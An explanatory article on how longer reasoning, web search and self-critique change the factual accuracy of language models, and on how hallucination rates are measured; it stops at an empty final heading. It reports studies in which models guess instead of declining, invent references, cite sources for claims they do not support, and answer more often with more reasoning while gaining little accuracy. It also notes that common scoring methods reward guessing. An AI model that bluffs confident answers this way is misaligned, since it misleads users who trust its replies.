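# How search and self-critique during reasoning affect the factual accuracy of AI answers

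## How reasoning models think, search and check, and how false claims are counted

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from the instructions, the question and everything it has written so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 series made the approach popular in late 2024, and the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work this way. Many of them also search the web while they reason, and reread and revise their drafts.

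Researchers disagree about how this extra work affects the accuracy of answers. Some hold that longer reasoning improves it, others that longer reasoning adds false claims unless the model gets new evidence along the way, and others that most of the improvement comes from search. The disagreement is partly about how models behave and partly about how to count false claims. Studies use "hallucination" for a statement that a model produces without support, but they use "hallucination rate" for several different fractions, so the same set of answers can score well on one and badly on another.

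### One question through three loops

Suppose someone asks what year the Halvorsen Bridge, a made-up bridge, opened to traffic. In this example, the right answer is 1937, and only a few web pages mention it.

A closed-book model, one with no search and no documents, has only the question and what it learned in training. Asked to date a road bridge, it might write two sentences, find no firm date and decline to answer if it has little room to reason. With more room, it might write that road bridges of this kind mostly date from the 1930s, that 1934 seems likely, and that a ferry stopped running at about that time, which would fit. Each sentence joins the text from which the model computes the next one, so the trace soon holds several remarks in favour of 1934, all written by the same model and all unchecked. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) give a real example in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models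 Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. When they asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, about an honour that a researcher had received, it declined to answer at low reasoning effort. At high effort it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and the answer was wrong. Longer reasoning can also lead to the right answer, still using only the model's own words, if the model learned the fact in training but needs to write down related facts before it can produce it.

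In a search loop, the model writes a query, reads what the search engine returns, and decides whether to open a page, search again or stop. OpenAI notes that some models also reason between tool calls. For the bridge, a first round might turn up a tourist page that dates the start of work to 1934, and a second round a county archive that dates the opening to 1937. The model is then working from text written by other people, which includes the right year. Searching also brings new ways to go wrong. The model may stop after the tourist page and report the start of construction as the opening, or the archive may have the wrong year. A deep research agent runs many such rounds and then writes a long report with citations.

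In self-critique, the model reviews its own draft or reasoning and revises it. Suppose the model writes, "The bridge opened in 1934, a year after the ferry closed in 1936." It then comments on this draft and writes a new one. It can notice that the dates contradict each other, but it cannot tell from the draft which one is wrong.

Rereading works better when the question already contains everything the answer needs. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two, rereads the question, spells the word out again and gets three. By contrast, a question that asks when a bridge opened does not contain the year. If a critic can also search, experimenters have to separate the effects of critique and search before they can attribute an improvement to either.

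### How developers and researchers set the length of reasoning

Most commercial models now have an effort level. OpenAI lists seven values (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), but each model accepts only some of them; GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, rejects "none". Claude models offer up to five levels, from low to max, and Google's Gemini 3 models offer up to four, from minimal to high. These levels are relative. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes its levels as guidelines that don't guarantee a specific number of tokens. Anthropic also warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. "High effort" in two studies may therefore mean quite different amounts of reasoning, even if both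 studies used models from the same company.

In Claude models, effort affects all the tokens the model uses, including those in tool calls, not just the reasoning trace. Anthropic notes that lower effort levels tend to produce fewer tool calls. In long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort. Raising effort with search switched on may therefore increase both the amount of reasoning and the amount of evidence, which is a good reason to look at closed-book experiments separately. According to Anthropic, effort barely changes the length of the visible answer on Claude Fable 5.2.

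A token budget is an older and more direct control. The developer sets a target number of thinking tokens, which Google says the model may overshoot or undershoot. The budget runs from 128 to 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0, which turns thinking off, to 24,576 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google and Anthropic have been moving away from budgets. Google recommends thinking levels instead from Gemini 3 onwards, and Anthropic's *migration guide* states that Claude Fable 5 returns an error if a request contains a thinking budget, because the model now determines how much to think. Many experiments in 2025 set budgets, so researchers cannot repeat them in quite the same form on the newest Claude models.

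Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can control the length of its reasoning more bluntly, with a method that Muennighoff and colleagues named budget forcing. A reasoning model ends its trace by writing a special marker, then gives the answer. Researchers can shorten the reasoning by inserting that marker early. To lengthen it, they suppress the marker whenever the model produces it and append the word "Wait" to the trace, so the model keeps reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a stricter variant, which keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens and only then allows the marker.

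Muennighoff and colleagues tried the method on s1-32B, a model they had trained on 1,000 worked examples. Its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The gain had levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found the effect inconsistent, with s1 doing better after the fourth "Wait" and worse after the fifth. It traced most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning to the other half of the method, which cuts the reasoning short. If a chart shows accuracy rising with reasoning length, and its shortest lengths come from reasoning that was cut off, the rise shows that interrupting the model lowers accuracy. It may be little evidence about the effect of pushing the model past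 its natural stopping point.

Outsiders often cannot read the trace. OpenAI's programming interface hides the reasoning tokens, which number from a few hundred to tens of thousands per answer. Customers still pay for these tokens, and they take up room in the context window (the limited amount of text a model can work from). Google provides only summaries of the model's thoughts.

### False claims, invented references and unsupported citations

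The finished answer on the Halvorsen Bridge could contain three kinds of mistake. Wrongly giving 1934 as the year the bridge opened would be a false claim. Citing a history of the region's bridges that nobody wrote would be an invented reference. Citing the real archive page for the statement that the king cut the ribbon would be an unsupported citation, because the page does not mention a king.

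These errors can occur independently. An answer may give the right year, 1937, but credit it to a book that does not exist, which counts as an error in a study of references but not in a study of claims. Unsupported citations are the hardest to spot, because checking that the source exists does not reveal the error. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions. A model cited the correct paper, with the correct authors and year, for the statement that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

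Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It is neither one of these errors nor a success, and a study's results can depend heavily on how it scores abstentions.

### Wrong answers and the answer rate

Counting is simplest for short questions with a single right answer. A grader, usually another language model that has the reference answer in front of it, marks each response as correct, wrong or not attempted. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for this, compared 300 of its verdicts with human ones and found two disagreements. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The answer rate is the share of all questions that it tries to answer. Every attempt is either right or wrong, so with each quantity as a share of all questions:

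wrong answers = answer rate − accuracy

Suppose a model attempts 50% of the questions and answers 20% of all questions correctly, so it is wrong on 30%. If longer reasoning leads it to attempt 70% and accuracy stays at 20%, it is wrong on 50%, because it declines fewer questions without getting any more right. A study that reported only accuracy would show no change.

Real models can differ in this way. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models to describe people, places and other entities, and first checked whether each response matched the entity. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave matching responses to 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. By subtraction, Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. The two models had the same breadth of knowledge by this measure, but Gemma, which rarely declined, gave almost twice as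 many false descriptions.

Zhao and colleagues write the same relation as a product, the answer rate times the share of attempts that are wrong. In the example above, that share rises from 60% to about 71%. A model that attempts more questions therefore gives fewer wrong answers only if that share falls enough to offset the extra attempts. Some graders also mark answers as partly correct, and these must also be subtracted from the answer rate.

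### What a hallucination rate is a share of

Zhao and colleagues divide the wrong answers by all questions, and call the result the hallucination ratio. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test of 6,000 questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, leave the correct answers out of the denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

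This fraction shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants that must remember earlier conversations, has a similar measure. It takes all the responses that are not correct and counts the share in which the model did not refuse. Applied to the invented model above, the possible bases give these figures:

| | Before | After |
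|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 20% |
| Answer rate | 50% | 70% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 60% | 71% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 37.5% | 62.5% |

All three rates rise together in this example, but they do not always do so across models. Jackson and colleagues instructed models to answer only when confident. They found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high effort were equally accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, or roughly 39% and 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku was much less accurate, at 16%, but its hallucination rate was only 26%, or about 22% of all questions.

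Claude Fable 5.1, a far stronger model from 2026, had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model was wrong on about 24% of all questions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Those made up 33% of the total for Fable 5.1, which gives a rate of about 73%. Its published hallucination rate would therefore be nearly three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, even though it gives about the same number of wrong answers per hundred questions and about four times as many right ones.

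MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, was at the other end of that ranking, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. It declined or gave a partial answer on nearly every question it could not get right. A low rate among questions not answered correctly can come from caution alone, though strong models also achieve low rates. On a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Both ways of counting hallucinations are valid. Wrong answers as a share of all questions indicate how many errors a user should expect, while wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly measure how readily a model guesses. On the second measure, a hallucination rate of 73% means that the model gave wrong answers to 73% of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that 73% of all its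 answers were false.

### How HalluHard grades long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so researchers usually count errors per claim rather than per answer. They break the answer into single claims, check each one and report the share that fail. HalluHard, a fairly demanding benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, uses this method.

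The benchmark starts from 950 seed questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions are based on scientific papers from up to 2023, half with over 1,000 citations and half more obscure, with 5 to 30. After the model under test answers a seed question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-ups, one at a time, for three turns in total. Every question includes an instruction to put citations next to factual claims. The conversations have several turns because a model sees its own earlier answers and may build on the mistakes in them. In the research conversations, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn came back later, depending on the model.

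Answers are graded claim by claim. A language model extracts statements that name a source and credit some content to it. It skips bare references and expressions of doubt, so a false sentence without a citation can go uncounted. Another model plans web searches for each claim, in at most five rounds, and stops when the evidence seems sufficient. The program fetches the full text of selected web pages and PDF files and keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. A judge then gives separate verdicts on the reference (whether the source exists with the details given) and on the content (whether the source says what the claim credits to it). The claim counts as a hallucination if either verdict is negative, and partial support counts as no support.

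To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions in each of the three fields with citations and checked five claims per response, or up to 1,500 claims per field. The resulting rate is the share of checked claims that are false, not the number of false claims in a whole answer, which is higher for longer answers at the same rate. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages and functions that do not exist and counts the entire response as incorrect if it finds one. HalluHard's headline figures average all four fields, so they combine per-claim and per-response rates. These figures include the best result in the February study, about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search.

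All of this depends on how accurate the judge is. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours extracting and checking a little over 120 claims from ten research answers. HalluHard's judge matched their verdicts on whether a source supports the content in 87.9% of cases, while the older, widely used Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) matched them in 81.8%. The students agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases. HalluHard's judge matched the students' verdicts on whether the reference itself is correct in 97.0% of cases, and SAFE did so in 94.0%.

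SAFE reads only the short snippets that a search engine returns, which explains about half of the cases where it got the content wrong and HalluHard's judge got it right. One claim concerned what a long physics review says about a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because no snippet mentioned the decay, while HalluHard's judge found the passage in the full text. Still, the gap between the two methods is about seven claims out of 120, all from one field, so its exact size is uncertain. In a separate check on legal claims, a human annotator agreed with HalluHard's judge on content in 86 of 100 cases.

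Many of the remaining disagreements were over strictness. HalluHard's judge failed one reference because the model wrote that the article ended on page 644 instead of 645, but the human annotators accepted it. The judge also rejected a summary of a psychology book because the model had added sample classroom questions that aren't in the book, which a more lenient reader would have accepted as illustration. A stricter or looser judge would raise or lower every model's rate, so HalluHard's figures are more reliable for comparing models under the same judge than for measuring how often a model misleads its readers.

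## The view that longer reasoning makes answers more accurate

A model that reasons before it answers can split a compound question into steps. If asked which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died, it can first write down the year, 1973, and then look for an album from that year. It can recall facts linked to the answer, which may make the answer easier to retrieve. It can also list several candidates, compare them, and decline to answer if none holds up. Researchers who expect longer reasoning to help see many wrong answers as retrieval failures, in which the model learned the fact in training but could not produce it when asked.

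### Retrieving facts the model has learned

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they turned reasoning off, gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it to supply the answer. They then asked about the fact without the article, in different wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, that share fell to 11% or 12%.

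By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. Reasoning helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20 points for facts from the least-read fifth of the pages and by 11 points for facts from the most-read fifth. These results are good evidence that reasoning helps models retrieve facts they have stored. They are little evidence on whether reasoning makes a model better at declining to answer, because the models attempted nearly every question.

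Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning improves accuracy, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then took the related facts from that reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It again named the right king. When they gave it meaningless filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh. Across two sets of 1,000 short questions, such lists of facts reproduced most of the benefit of reasoning. That comparison counts a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts is right, so it measures what a model can recall, which is more than a user who asks once will get.

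Some of the benefit comes from the length of the trace, regardless of its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the whole trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% reported for ordinary traces. Writing the sentence only once helped less, because the model does some computation for each token, whatever the token is. On this set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank.

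Splitting questions into steps seems to matter less here. Reasoning did not help noticeably more with the complex questions in SimpleQA Verified than with the simple ones, although the set contains few complex questions and the margins of error are wide.

The facts a model recalls in its trace can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check each fact. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, which explains part of that gap, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question. Keeping only traces whose facts passed the check would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

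Reasoning models may not yet recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that telling these models to think step by step improved their answers to trivia questions, though they do not need that instruction in mathematics. Further training on trivia questions also improved the models' recall.

### Turning reasoning on

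Zhao and colleagues compared six models with reasoning off and on, without search. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions often require several facts. When reasoning was on, it was mostly at a low setting, such as low effort for GPT-5 or a 256-token budget for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the average trace was between about 190 and 1,000 tokens long. The figures below are percentages of all questions, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

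| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, correct | FRAMES, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 |
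| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 |

Accuracy rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, and wrong answers fell in eight. GPT-5's results on SimpleQA are some of the strongest evidence for this view. With longer reasoning, it gave twice as many right answers, and its share of wrong answers fell by almost ten percentage points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the main exception. It declined 58% of the SimpleQA questions without reasoning and about 30% with it. The share of its attempts that were right barely changed, from 30% to 32%, so it gave more wrong answers because it attempted more questions. GPT-5 also gave more wrong answers with reasoning on FRAMES, where it had declined 75% of the questions without reasoning, but the share of its attempts that were right rose from 58% to 81%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave more wrong answers with reasoning on SimpleQA, but its prompts also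 differed, because Zhao and colleagues told it to use its whole thinking budget when reasoning was on.

On SimpleQA, by contrast, Qwen3-8B attempted 81% of the questions without reasoning and 33% with it, so its wrong answers fell by 47 percentage points while its accuracy dropped slightly. This could count as detecting gaps in its knowledge, and it is useful to anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one, but the model did not recall any more facts.

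All these changes come from letting a model reason fairly briefly instead of not at all. In the same researchers' main experiments, raising reasoning effort further added little accuracy for most models.

### Training models on factual reasoning

Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, tried to teach models to reason about facts. They collected reasoning traces from two large models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, on about 3,500 compound questions. They then collected a second set using Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores facts as labelled links between people, places and things. They followed chains of links from the entities in each question, wrote these paths out as text and gave them to the two models to draw on. The resulting traces were about a third shorter, and 65% ended in the right answer, compared with 49% of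 the first set.

They then fine-tuned six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on each set of traces, and tested them without the graph. For comparison, they also ran four other models and the original six, with and without an instruction to think step by step. This made 168 runs across six datasets and 22,600 questions. Models with up to 1.5 billion parameters gained as much as 10 points in a single attempt, while those with 3 billion or more gained little. Gekhman and colleagues also found that weaker models gained more from reasoning, though GPT-5's large gains in the table above don't fit that pattern.

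Zhang and colleagues also report a gain of 2% to 8% from giving the fine-tuned models more computation, either as more attempts or as longer traces. The chance that at least one attempt was right kept rising up to 16 attempts per question, but a user would not know which attempt was right. A majority vote, which a user could apply, did best with two attempts and then got worse. Even that peak is doubtful, because they counted ties as correct. Two different answers always tie, so a vote between two attempts was counted as correct whenever either was right.

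Accuracy rose with longer traces up to a budget of 2,048 tokens, then levelled off. The traces in the training data averaged between about 700 and 1,450 tokens, so, as with s1, part of the rise probably comes from cutting traces short at the smallest budgets, 256 and 512 tokens.

*Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2026), the published version of this work, extends the tests to eight models and 23,900 questions. It reports gains of 6 to 14 points over the original models when each has several attempts. The method helped considerably with questions that require three or more links in the knowledge graph. That result is better evidence for splitting questions into steps than anything in SimpleQA Verified.

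### Legal questions at different effort levels

All of these tests use short answers, but HalluHard's legal questions require long answers with citations. Fan and colleagues ran those questions without web search at several levels of effort. The rates below are shares of the checked claims.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Claims | Unique references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
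| GPT-5.2 | low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

GPT-5.2's rate fell by almost 18 points from no reasoning to low effort. It was another three points lower at high effort, though the result at medium effort was worse. The claims at each level come from only 100 conversations, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Opus 4.5's rate hardly changed, but the comparison doesn't include a setting without reasoning for that model, so adding reasoning may have produced a similar initial improvement.

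A model can lower its failure rate by making fewer and safer claims, but GPT-5.2 did not do this. It made more claims at high effort than without reasoning, and the number that failed fell from about 590 to about 380. Opus 4.5 also made more claims at high effort, but its failure rate stayed almost the same, so the number that failed rose from about 550 to about 650.

GPT-5.2 gained much less outside law. At its default effort, reasoning lowered the rate by 13 points on legal questions, but by only 4 on research questions and 5 on programming, and the rate on medical guidelines rose by 1. Many of the legal questions resemble bar exam problems, in which the model has to apply a rule to a described case. Reasoning may help more with these than with questions about the contents of a particular paper or guideline.

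### Why some reasoning models do no better

Reasoning did not lower the hallucination rate of DeepSeek's models on HalluHard. Averaged over its four fields, the rate was 76.8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 75.8% for DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning. Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure or invented artworks, papers and facts. GPT-5.2 declined to answer more of them with reasoning than without, while DeepSeek-Reasoner tended to decline fewer than DeepSeek-Chat.

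Training methods may explain some of these differences. One of the two main methods, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate long written-out reasoning. This is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the examples. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with the models they were built from, or the nearest available ones, on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions.

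All four models trained with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning became more accurate on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Most models trained with reinforcement learning alone became less accurate, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. All five distilled models also lost accuracy, by 0.4 to 9.6 points when averaged over the two sets. Yao and colleagues attribute the losses to two behaviors. Some models repeated the same underlying mistake in one line of thought after another, and some gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning.

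These groups are small, and companies tend to use both stages for their flagship models, which may be better for other reasons. Yao and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so a model that learned to decline more often would look worse. Distillation does not always do harm, since Zhang and colleagues' small models improved with fine-tuning alone. But their examples were about facts, whereas developers train reasoning mostly on mathematics, logic and code. *KnowRL*, by Ren, Qiao and colleagues, changes the reinforcement learning instead. It checks the individual facts in a trace against known ones, because rewarding only the final answer can reinforce invented steps that happen to lead to a correct answer.

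In OpenAI's August 2025 figures for GPT-5, the apparent benefit of reasoning also depends on which models one compares. With browsing on, 4.5% of the claims in gpt-5-thinking's answers to ChatGPT users were incorrect, compared with 9.6% for gpt-5-main, the faster model. In the previous generation, the rates were nearly the same, at 12.7% for the reasoning model o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o. These are all separate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap between the two GPT-5 models.

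### Questions about a world the model can see

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that hardly depend on recall. The model reads a description of a small grid of rooms, a chess position or the log of a programming session, and answers questions about it. The results therefore bear on the other proposed benefits of reasoning, such as working in steps and noticing what the evidence doesn't settle.

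With reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate in chess fell from 48.3% to 0.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 39.7% to 19.8%. But models without reasoning had only 256 tokens for their answers, which left them little room to work out a position. On the programming logs, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose steadily with reasoning effort, from 79.2% to 86.2%. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 94.9% as soon as it reasoned at all, but did not improve steadily with more effort.

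In the grid worlds, reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. On the hardest levels, Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 17.9% of the time with reasoning and 20.0% without. But on questions about cause and effect, such as which tiles a flood would leave passable, error rates rose with reasoning from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus 4.6. Liu and colleagues suspect that longer traces gave the models more chances to invent intermediate states.

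Some questions about the programming logs couldn't be answered from the logs, and the model was supposed to say so. GPT-5.5 did this less reliably at low, medium and extra-high reasoning effort than with no reasoning. It did better only at high effort, where it still got about one in six of these questions wrong.

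## The view that longer reasoning without new evidence adds false claims

The idea that reasoning makes models invent more facts reached the news in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card, or safety report, for its new models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had tested both models and the older o1 on SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

| Model | PersonQA, accuracy | PersonQA, hallucination rate | SimpleQA, accuracy | SimpleQA, hallucination rate |
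|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often. OpenAI had expected a weak result from o4-mini, because smaller models know less. It noted that o3 made more claims, and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but said that explaining the cause would take further research.

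OpenAI did not say whether its hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those attempted. Each model's accuracy and hallucination rate never add up to more than 100%, so both are probably shares of all questions. In that case, o1 attempted 63% of the PersonQA questions and got a quarter of those wrong, while o3 attempted 92% and got 36% of those wrong. The extra attempts alone would have raised the hallucination rate from 16% to about 23%. The rest of the rise came from o3 getting a larger share of its attempts wrong, perhaps because the questions that o1 declined were harder. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was unsure that the result deserved dozens of headlines. He added that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA.

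o1 and o3 are separate models with separate training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of longer reasoning. Researchers can isolate it only by giving one model the same questions and varying how long it reasons.

### The same questions at several lengths

Zhao and colleagues did this with 14 models, from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro down to open models with 7 billion parameters, between June 2025 and March 2026. None of the models could search. They answered the 800 SimpleQA and 824 FRAMES questions described earlier, plus 600 from FACTS Parametric, which resemble search engine queries ("highest hockey stadium in india").

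They lengthened the reasoning in three ways. They ran OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini at low and high effort, and at medium where it was available. They gave the Gemini 2.5 models reasoning budgets of 256 to 2,048 tokens and Claude Sonnet 4 budgets of 1,024 to 4,096. With the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's distilled models, they used budget forcing, appending "Wait" up to 12 times.

The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure, and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then refused to answer over 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for these two. They simply asked GPT-5 mini for the answer, and told Claude to use up its thinking budget.

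Longer reasoning rarely made the models more accurate. o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort, although their traces more than doubled in length. Only the two Gemini 2.5 models improved consistently. They gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budgets had often cut their reasoning short. As with s1, the gain is therefore weak evidence about reasoning beyond a model's natural stopping point.

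The number of wrong answers changed much more. The table shows the change on SimpleQA, in percentage points of all questions, for the models with the clearest shifts.

| Model | How the reasoning grew | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | low to high effort | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | low to high effort | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | low to high effort | +12 |
| GPT-5 | low to high effort | +9 |
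| Gemini 2.5 Flash | larger token budget | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | added "Wait" | a drop of more than 12 |

With 800 questions, a rise of 25 points means about 200 more wrong answers, far too many to be due to chance. The OpenAI models followed the same trend on the other two sets. Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers fell by 8.0 points on FACTS Parametric but by only 1.7 on FRAMES, or about 14 questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved by around 8 points on both, though it still gave more wrong answers than two smaller open models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B.

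These results fit with the gains from turning reasoning on. A little reasoning removed many errors, but a lot more reasoning brought back over a third of them for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, and nearly all of them for GPT-5. GPT-5 still gave far more right answers with this much reasoning than with none.

Whether GPT-5 was worse at high effort than at low depends on what a wrong answer costs. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines the three possible outcomes:

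F-score = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + 2 × wrong + declined)

GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at around 52% while its reasoning grew tenfold. Its wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points, so its right answers must have risen by roughly two or three points to keep the score level. The F-score gives a wrong answer only twice the weight of a refusal, so the additional right answers were enough to offset the additional wrong ones. Low effort was better for someone who would much rather have no answer than a wrong one.

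### Declined questions that became wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers at a shorter and a longer reasoning setting to find out where the extra errors came from. For each question that a model got wrong at only one setting, they checked whether it had answered correctly or declined to answer at the other.

When gpt-oss-20b made new errors on SimpleQA with longer reasoning, 95.0% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. The share was above 85% on the other two sets. Longer reasoning therefore seldom replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The improvements also came mostly from changes in abstention. Grok-3 mini declined to answer in 93.1% of the cases where it avoided an earlier error on SimpleQA, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did so in 88.8%, so these two models made fewer mistakes without recalling many more facts.

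The 95.0% figure is not very surprising, because small models get few SimpleQA questions right. gpt-oss-20b probably had few correct answers that could become errors, so most of its new errors had to come from questions it had declined. Some of the switches would presumably also happen between two runs at the same effort, and the comparison does not separate these out. But random switching would go in both directions, so it cannot account for a net rise of 25 points.

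Gemini 2.5 Pro did use extra reasoning to get more answers right. When its budget on FRAMES rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors it avoided became correct answers. One question asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model worked out a birth year of 1958 but then wrongly named Harold Macmillan. With 512, it had room to combine facts it already had. It worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, went through the prime ministers of the decade and correctly named Harold Wilson.

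The instruction to abstain also affects the results. When Zhao and colleagues left it out for four models on SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B answered over 90% of the questions wrong, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash over 70%. Longer reasoning did not consistently lower those rates. A model with error rates this high declines few questions, so longer reasoning can turn few abstentions into new errors. The researchers do not determine why longer reasoning makes many models more willing to answer, though they note that common scoring methods reward guessing.

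### How a guess hardens into an answer

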